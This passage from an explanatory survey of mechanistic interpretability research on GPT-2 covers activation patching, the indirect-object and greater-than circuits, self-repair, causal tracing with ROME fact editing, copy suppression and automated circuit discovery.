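The design of the model seems to matter more than its size. In 2023, OpenAI found that its method worked less well on larger models, and universal neurons were rarer in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, so size alone is unlikely to make neurons easier to interpret. But Bills and colleagues also got higher scores from models trained with different activation functions. Cammarata reports a similar effect in an early image model. Changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to between 99% and 100%. If this carries over to language models,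 GPT-2's neurons may really be harder to interpret than Qwen's.

The tools have improved since GPT-4 wrote each description from a handful of passages, without being able to run experiments. Methods that look only at the text up to the activating token also miss neurons that predict the next one. Cammarata found that some of the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat". The " an" neuron would cause the same problem. GPT-2's later layers contain many neurons that promote particular tokens, so the method was probably responsible for some of GPT-4's failures there.

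The change in criterion is the easiest to see. Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero. Tigges and colleagues focus on the strongest few percent, arguing that weaker activations have little effect, and Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it writes. The last two criteria are reasonable if the aim is to explain what the model does, but they also make it easier for a neuron to pass. A full account of the model would still have to cover the weak activations, whose combined effect is small but not zero.

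Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, because none of the 2026 studies included GPT-2. One way to separate them would be to run the new agents on GPT-2 XL and score their descriptions under both the old criterion and the new one. If the scores stayed low under both, the cause would be GPT-2 itself. Until someone does this, the 90% figure is little evidence about GPT-2, and the 2023 descriptions are best treated as guesses about what each neuron responds to.

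## Changing activations to find causes: the name-prediction circuit

To test whether a prediction depends on a component, researchers change the component's activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Knowing what activates the component isn't enough to establish this. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this method to trace how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper's explanation involves 26 attention heads, and much of the later research on GPT-2 tests, extends or corrects it.

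### Ablation and patching

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It needs no other data and shows whether the model does worse without the component. But zero is an arbitrary value. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may rely on that vector as they would on a bias, and deleting it can do damage unrelated to the prompt. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation.

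Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This keeps whatever is the same across the set and removes what varies, so a drop in performance shows that the model needed the varying part. The choice of reference set determines what the experiment tests. Averaging over prompts like the one above would preserve the information that a name occurs twice, because every prompt repeats a name. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". They averaged each sentence template separately to avoid mixing a verb's activation with a noun's.

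Activation patching takes the replacement value from another specific prompt. It can run in two directions, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls noising and denoising. Noising runs the model on the normal prompt and inserts an activation from a corrupted one. If the right answer disappears, the model needed what the activation carried. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts an activation from the normal one. If the right answer comes back, that activation was enough to restore it.

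Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose the model answers correctly only if components A and B both work. Noising either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough by itself, noising A alone has no effect because B still works, while denoising either one restores the answer.

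Patching also detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Changing "John and Mary … John" to "John and Mary … Mary" changes the right answer and whether it is the first or second name. Changing it to "Mary and John … Mary" changes the right answer, but the answer is still the second name. Neither change would reveal a component that only detects that a name should come next. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can vary with the metric and how the prompt is corrupted, and recommends corrupting prompts by swapping tokens.

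A patched activation can affect everything after it, so ordinary patching doesn't show which later component used it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to the route from one sender to one receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the three-name prompt, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its original output. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
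3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver responds normally.

If performance drops, the receiver was using information from the sender. MLPs between the two respond normally in step 2, so a "direct" route in this study can pass through MLPs but not through other heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalized the technique into a way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located.

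### The task

The researchers call the task indirect object identification. They generated prompts from 15 templates, using both orders of the two names and random names, places and objects. The indirect object (IO) is the name that occurs once, here "Mary", and the subject (S) is the name that occurs twice, here "John". They used two metrics:

logit difference = logit(IO) − logit(S)

IO probability = the probability that the model gives to IO as the next token

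The logit difference is a good measure of how the model chooses between the two names because a component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't affect it. An example checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also favours the logit difference over raw probability.

Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave IO a higher probability than S 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes IO about 35 times as likely as S. The average IO probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words that aren't names, such as "the".

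A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The 26 heads do roughly this. Wang and colleagues found these heads by starting at the logits and working backward.

### Name movers and negative name movers

"Interpretability in the Wild" first path-patched each head's route to the logits at the last token, "to". Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

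The three helpful heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. The more they attend to a name, the more they write in the direction of that name's unembedding, with a correlation above 0.81. This suggests that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. For all three heads, it was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers call this percentage the copy score and the three heads name movers.

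Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, their copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and guess that these heads reduce the risk of confident mistakes.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. It suppresses "Mary" for the same reason, even though "Mary" is the right answer.

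To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything 10.7 does except copy suppression and ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText. Their score is

effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

where D is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. D_kept is the divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the divergence when the average replaces the head's whole direct effect. The result was 76.9%. That is unusually high for one head across ordinary text, though the account doesn't predict exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

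### How the name movers avoid "John"

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", the researchers used path patching to look for heads that affect the name movers' queries, which determine where they attend from the word "to". They found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the researchers call these four S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

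These heads could be passing on the name to avoid (a token signal), or the place to avoid (a position signal). The researchers separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. Replacing the names with random ones removes the token signal but keeps the position signal. Swapping "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal. The logit differences were:

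| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random token signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted token signal. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. When both signals are inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary".

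The position signal seems to be relative. Adding text before the sentence moved both occurrences of "John" by the same amount and barely changed the logit difference (3.56 before and 3.57 after). Wang and colleagues could not work out exactly what the signal encodes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues later used learned features to work out part of it in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

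### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from information that other heads have written at the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified two kinds of head that write there.

Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The others are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, here "went". As in the small models described earlier, they rely on previous-token heads to do this. An induction head normally predicts that "went" will come next, but in this task its output helps indicate where "John" occurred before. The researchers did not find out how it does this.

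They then patched in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from prompts with altered positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from prompts with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal, which the S-inhibition heads probably copy directly from the second "John".

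| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
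| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Mostly takes over if the name movers are missing |

Several of these labels also hold outside the task. On random sequences of tokens repeated twice, heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest scores for attending to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. In the hand analysis of layer 0's weights, 0.1 and 0.10 were also among the heads that attend to earlier copies.

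Other labels fit their heads less closely. Head 0.10 did not stand out on the random sequences, and head 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on "went". The labels also describe only what the heads do in this task, and Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have several unrelated roles.

### The backup heads

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Path patching the ablated model showed that other heads had taken over. Some that had barely affected the logits before were now the main ones raising the logit for "Mary", and head 10.7 had switched from lowering it to raising it slightly.

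The researchers picked eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend to both names equally and copy both, while 11.2 prefers the first "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The heads are therefore grouped by their effect after the name movers are removed, and they don't share one mechanism.

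### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. To run one on its own, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions where they have no role, which left 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs intact. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's.

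Faithfulness asks whether the two perform alike:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 0.46. But the result depends on how the other heads are ablated. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used activations from corrupted prompts instead of averages, and the same circuit's logit difference was then 4.11, above the full model's 3.55.

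A faithful circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism. If a model has two parallel circuits and either one is enough, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness therefore asks whether the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

If K is the one known circuit, the model still succeeds without it, but the explanation has nothing left, so the gap is large.

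There are too many subsets to test them all. The gap was small for ten random subsets and for each whole class of heads. But when the researchers built subsets step by step to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of these subsets contained heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three classes. The circuit clearly failed this test, and the researchers couldn't say what it was missing.

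Minimality asks whether every part is needed. For each component *v* in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components for which

|F(C without K and *v*) − F(C without K)| is large

Every head passed by changing the logit difference by at least 1% of 3.56, which is a low threshold. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 changed it only from 0.45 to 0.41. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which shows that 9.6 affects the circuit but not that it helps.

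The minimality results also list the intact circuit's logit difference as 2.62, which is 74% of the model's, not 87%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Later audits have raised further questions about the full circuit's size and scores.

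### What the circuit leaves out

The 26 heads don't perform the task alone. Every test left the MLPs, the LayerNorms and the embeddings intact, and the MLPs hold two thirds of the parameters in GPT-2 small's layers.

Ablating the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP has little effect, but ablating all 11 of the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs are therefore essential as a group, but the study doesn't explain what they do. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes the first MLP as an extension of the embedding and reports that the other MLPs still contributed little individually after further training on the task.

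The treatment of LayerNorm is a smaller gap. Wang and colleagues left out the final rescaling when they compared heads' outputs with the names' unembeddings, because their attempts to include it were complicated and gave similar results. Baroni and colleagues' versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm avoid this problem but differ slightly from the original.

The study also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Franco and Crovella made some progress by applying singular value decomposition to QK matrices in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024). Each head's QK matrix, with its biases included, gives 64 pairs of directions, and the attention score is the sum of one term per pair. When head 8.6 attends strongly to one token, about six terms consistently account for most of its score. The directions differ between heads. Previous-token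 head 4.11 mainly uses one pair, while duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, as expected if it has to compare whole tokens.

Restricting the search to these directions made it easier to see which earlier heads affect a later one. The restricted search recovered many of the known connections and also found heads missing from the original circuit. One is head 2.8, which attends to the verb (such as "gave") and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. Removing the shared directions from an earlier head's output usually made GPT-2 small do worse on the task, and strengthening them made it do better. The method shows which directions make up the attention scores, but most of these directions still have no description in words.

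Prompts outside the original set show another limit. The circuit detects repetition, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead.

This confirms that the model relies on repetition, but someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit. The circuit also doesn't explain why the model still usually gets these prompts right. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but favours the subject when the circuit runs on its own.

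### Self-repair and the meaning of an ablation

The backup heads show that a component's importance can be measured in at least two ways. Its direct effect is what it adds to the logits while every other component's output stays fixed, and its total effect is how much the model's output changes when the component is removed and later components can change their outputs in response. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching to the logits, which measures direct effects. If they had only ablated the three heads together, they would have seen a 5% drop and might have concluded that the heads hardly matter.

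In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the backups compensate. Removing the name movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Wang and colleagues suggested that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. When they ablated a middle attention layer on factual prompts, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Models can therefore develop this compensation without dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

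At least three mechanisms are involved. One is copy suppression. Without the name movers, "Mary" is no longer a strong prediction, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this. Another mechanism involves the backup heads, which attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and so attend to it more once the name movers are gone. It is still unclear what the backup heads detect, because removing the name's unembedding direction from the name movers' output makes little difference to most of them.

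LayerNorm is another mechanism, and it involves no response from any head or neuron. As in the earlier examples, removing a head often lowers σ, which enlarges everything that remains. If σ is S before the ablation and S′ after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

where the logits are shifted so that their average is zero. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

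Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived this formula and measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, including GPT-2 small and medium. On the tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, LayerNorm made up for roughly 30% of that effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. MLP neurons also contributed, because some normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is gone.

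Self-repair was incomplete on average but varied widely across tokens, and on some it more than made up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is a side effect of giving the model activations that no real input would produce. Zero ablation distorts the vector's length most, so they suggest avoiding it or holding LayerNorm's scale fixed during an ablation.

They also found that the backup heads move names on ordinary text even when nothing has been removed, so these heads probably don't exist only as backups. They may be ordinary name movers that are inactive in this task because earlier heads have already moved the name.

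If ablating one head has only a small effect, therefore, either the head was unnecessary or something else took over its function. Because this compensation is incomplete, ablating an important head usually still has a noticeable effect, but a threshold can misclassify a head whose effect is borderline.

To find the backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and rank heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup from Wang's list ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When three other heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the figure fell to 40%, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to how badly the model is doing.

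The method requires removing a known set of heads first, so it can extend a circuit but not find one from scratch. Its results were also much weaker beyond the documented backup heads. Across twelve tests on GPT-2 small covering four kinds of head, its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

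## Other behaviours traced by intervention, by hand and by machine

The name-prediction study traced attention heads and left the MLPs unexplained. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* describes a circuit that relies mainly on MLPs. It lets GPT-2 small continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

### Comparing years

GPT-2's vocabulary splits "1732" into "17" and "32", so the end of the second year is a single token. Some common years, such as 1700, are one token, and the researchers left them out. They filled the sentence with 120 nouns and with start years from the 1100s to the 1700s, and measured

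probability difference = Σ_{y > s} p(y) − Σ_{y ≤ s} p(y)

where *s* is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit token *y*. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

For path patching, the researchers used corrupted prompts whose start year ended in "01", so a component that receives this input lacks the information needed to rule out years that are too early. Working back from the logits, they found four MLPs, in layers 8 to 11, and seven heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the name-prediction circuit.

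The heads attend from the last token to the start year and write a vector close to that year's unembedding. The MLPs turn this into a preference for later years. Patching an MLP's direct route to the logits, or its routes through later MLPs, showed how each one contributes:

| MLP | Years that its output favours | Drop when direct route patched | Drop when indirect routes patched |
|---|---|---|---|
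| 8 | No greater-than pattern | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | All later years | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | All later years | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the next 50 years | Not reported | None possible |

No single neuron in MLP 10 can make the comparison, because each neuron ranks the tokens in a fixed order, while the correct cut-off depends on the start year. Most of the layer's 3,072 neurons made almost no difference when patched, and the ten most important ones together roughly compute greater-than.

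To test the whole circuit, the researchers gave its connections the real prompt and the rest of the model the "01" prompt. The probability difference was 72.7%, which is 89% of the full model's (the paper prints 89.5%). When they swapped the two prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model assigned more probability to years that were too early. The heads in the circuit still received their normal input in the first test, so that test doesn't show how earlier layers prepare the start year for them.

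It is also unclear how the MLPs use the heads' output. The vectors for different start years lie in order along a curve when plotted along their two main directions. This curve looks like a natural basis for comparing numbers, but removing those two directions barely changed the model's performance. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could find in the heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%.

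The circuit works on some other prompts too. With only its connections intact, GPT-2 small kept 98.8% of its performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges. On a list of rising numbers it kept 67.8%, or 90.3% once the researchers added MLP 7 and two more heads to the circuit. The same circuit causes GPT-2 small to wrongly predict a number above 32 when the war *ended* in 1732 and *started* in 17__. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model predicts 32 and relies on other heads and MLPs. The researchers place the mechanism somewhere between memorised answers and real arithmetic.

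### Both circuits in a model half as deep

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) looked for the name-prediction and greater-than circuits in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained partly to imitate GPT-2 small's output probabilities.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Names: accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Names: logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Years: accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
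| Years: probability of a later year | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 33.0 | 49.3 |

DistilGPT-2 does worse than chance on names because it tends to choose the repeated name, and none of the heads that most resemble the name movers attends selectively to the right one. When predicting years, it gives valid answers 87.7% as much probability as GPT-2 small does. Its head 4.1 has a similar attention pattern to head 9.1 in GPT-2 small, with an average correlation of 0.945.

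Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that training moved the comparison head to a shallower layer, but the head may simply have been copied there. DistilGPT-2 began with copies of every other layer of GPT-2 small. If its layer 4 came from layer 9, as the study pairs them, then head 4.1 began as a copy of head 9.1 and only had to stay the same. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 would have been copied in the same layer, but the induction heads in layers 5 and 6 would not have been copied. Their absence might explain why the name circuit and the greater-than circuit had different outcomes. The name circuit works in stages that depend on one another, while the heads in the greater-than circuit mostly do the same job in parallel, so it can lose several and still work.

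### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
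2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the prediction.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put one saved activation back in its original place. Everything after it responds normally.

The activation's indirect effect is

indirect effect = P_restored("Seattle") − P_corrupted("Seattle")

On 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL normally completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. As expected, restoring the residual stream at the end of the prompt in the last layers recovered the answer. More surprisingly, restoring it at the last token of the subject's name did too. Restoring a single vector at that token, in layer 15, raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

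The researchers then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single one had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, ten MLPs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points and ten attention blocks by 1.6. They also restored the residual stream vector while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the vector then lost its effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers. The middle MLPs must therefore do something essential with the subject.

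Meng and colleagues propose that these MLPs detect the subject and add stored information about it to the stream, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. The effect appeared only when ten layers were restored together, so the evidence points to a region of the model rather than any one layer.

### Editing a fact

If the middle MLPs store facts, changing the weights of one should change a fact. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to do this. It treats the MLP's output matrix W as a memory that returns the value W*k* when given the key *k*. The key is the full list of the layer's 6,400 neuron activations, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key.

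To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds the key *k*\*, the average activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after various short openings. It then uses gradient descent to find a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject. The new matrix is

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

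C is the sum of *kk*ᵀ over keys collected from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ times k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps this change small for activation patterns common in ordinary text. The edit can change all 10.2 million entries of the matrix, but two vectors totalling 8,000 numbers describe it completely.

The researchers tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. They checked whether the edited model preferred the false answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether similar subjects kept their true answers:

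| GPT-2 XL | False answer preferred | Same, prompt reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training on the false fact, one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in several contexts. It still wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. The edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's famous landmark.

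Edits at the last subject token generalised best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the middle MLPs store facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match holds for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit to a given layer should work best on the facts that trace most strongly to it. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. They report similar results for GPT-2 XL.

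ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there may have been little variation for the tracing results to explain. Success on reworded prompts varied much more, but there too the tracing results explained only another 2.4% of the variation. The link was closest when Hase and colleagues redesigned the edit to resemble tracing, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target, but even then tracing explained only about another 3%.

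The two studies are compatible because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. On average, tracing and editing both point to the early-to-middle layers, but they may point to different layers for a particular fact. An edit can also succeed without replacing the stored fact, by adding a vector that outweighs what the other layers write. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer *can* supply an answer, which is weak evidence that it normally does.

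### Sentiment

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) patched activations between sentences that differed in sentiment, one layer of GPT-2 small at a time. To measure the effect, Hatua trained a probe, a simple classifier that labels sentiment as positive or negative from the last layer's activations. The probe was 95% accurate.

When the two sentences differed in a single word, such as "wonderful" and "horrible", patching layers 0 to 3 had a strong effect at that word's position, and the effect was nearly the same whatever the surrounding sentence. Another 8,000 pairs mostly changed the context, for example through negation, sarcasm or the type of film under review. For these, layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%, although Hatua had expected the middle layers to matter most. For 13 of 15 kinds of change, the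 three most important layers were 9, 10 and 11.

Hatua concludes that GPT-2 handles most kinds of context through one shared process in its late layers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the early layers. The probe reads the last layer, so a patch at layer 11 changes its input almost directly, while a patch at layer 0 has to pass through 11 more layers. That alone could make the effect grow towards the end of the model. As with the lenses, finding sentiment in the activations doesn't show that GPT-2 uses it.

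### One head on ordinary text

These studies all started from a task, but McDougall and colleagues started from head 10.7 in GPT-2 small and looked for a description of it that holds on ordinary web text. Their answer was copy suppression, described earlier, which explains 76.9% of the head's direct effect.

Part of their evidence comes from the weights. They built token tables for the head after passing each embedding through the first MLP, whose output all later layers can read. The OV table shows that for 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token makes the head suppress it more than all but at most nine others. For the QK table, they used a token's unembedding as the query, to stand for a residual stream that already predicts that token. The best-matching key was the same token in 95.7% of cases. The match was much weaker when the query was the token's embedding, so the head isn't just matching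 the current token to earlier copies of it.

They also looked at the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In a sample of these, 80% passed three checks:

- A token from earlier in the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

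The researchers arrived at 76.9% by keeping the head's output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the attended token's own logit. The first restriction alone preserved 95.2% of the head's effect, and the second alone preserved 81.1%. Most of the effect that copy suppression fails to explain therefore comes from what the head writes rather than where it attends. The explained share rose to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most.

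Removing the head's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Training may have produced the head because of this effect on confidence, but McDougall and colleagues also consider other explanations, such as a need to correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

Few heads have such a compact description. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's tool for browsing what a head does across a large body of text, and find that this rarely matches what the head's role on a narrow task would suggest. Their case studies are of Claude Haiku 3.5, not GPT-2. One head, known from earlier work to help measure line width, also links the two tokens of a year and the pieces of a long word. It attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. Another head, known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions,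 seems more broadly to find whichever earlier content the model is about to repeat.

"Negative name mover" describes what copy suppression by head 10.7 looks like on one kind of prompt. The heads in the greater-than circuit may instead have several separate uses. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 have at least two known uses, and we can't infer much about the rest of what they do from their role in comparing years.

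### Automated circuit search

Path patching by hand means deciding again and again which route to test next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the procedure into an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher supplies prompts, corrupted versions of them, and a threshold τ. ACDC treats the model as a network of heads and MLPs joined by connections through the residual stream, and works backward from the output:

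1. Take the latest component that it has not yet examined, beginning with the output itself.
2. For each connection into that component, replace the signal with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's output moves from the original, usually by KL divergence. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move to the next component back, skipping any that no longer connect to the output.

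On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. The study that traced this circuit by hand had already found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in its circuit.

ACDC's result depends on τ, the measure and the order of the search. If either of two components is enough alone, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. The choice of measure matters most for heads that make the right answer less likely. Deleting a negative name mover improves the logit difference, so a search using that measure discards it. Conmy and colleagues report that automated methods tended to miss these heads.

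ACDC is also slow, because each connection needs its own run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching, the gradient shortcut mentioned earlier, to estimate all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (u_corrupted − u_clean) · ∂L/∂v

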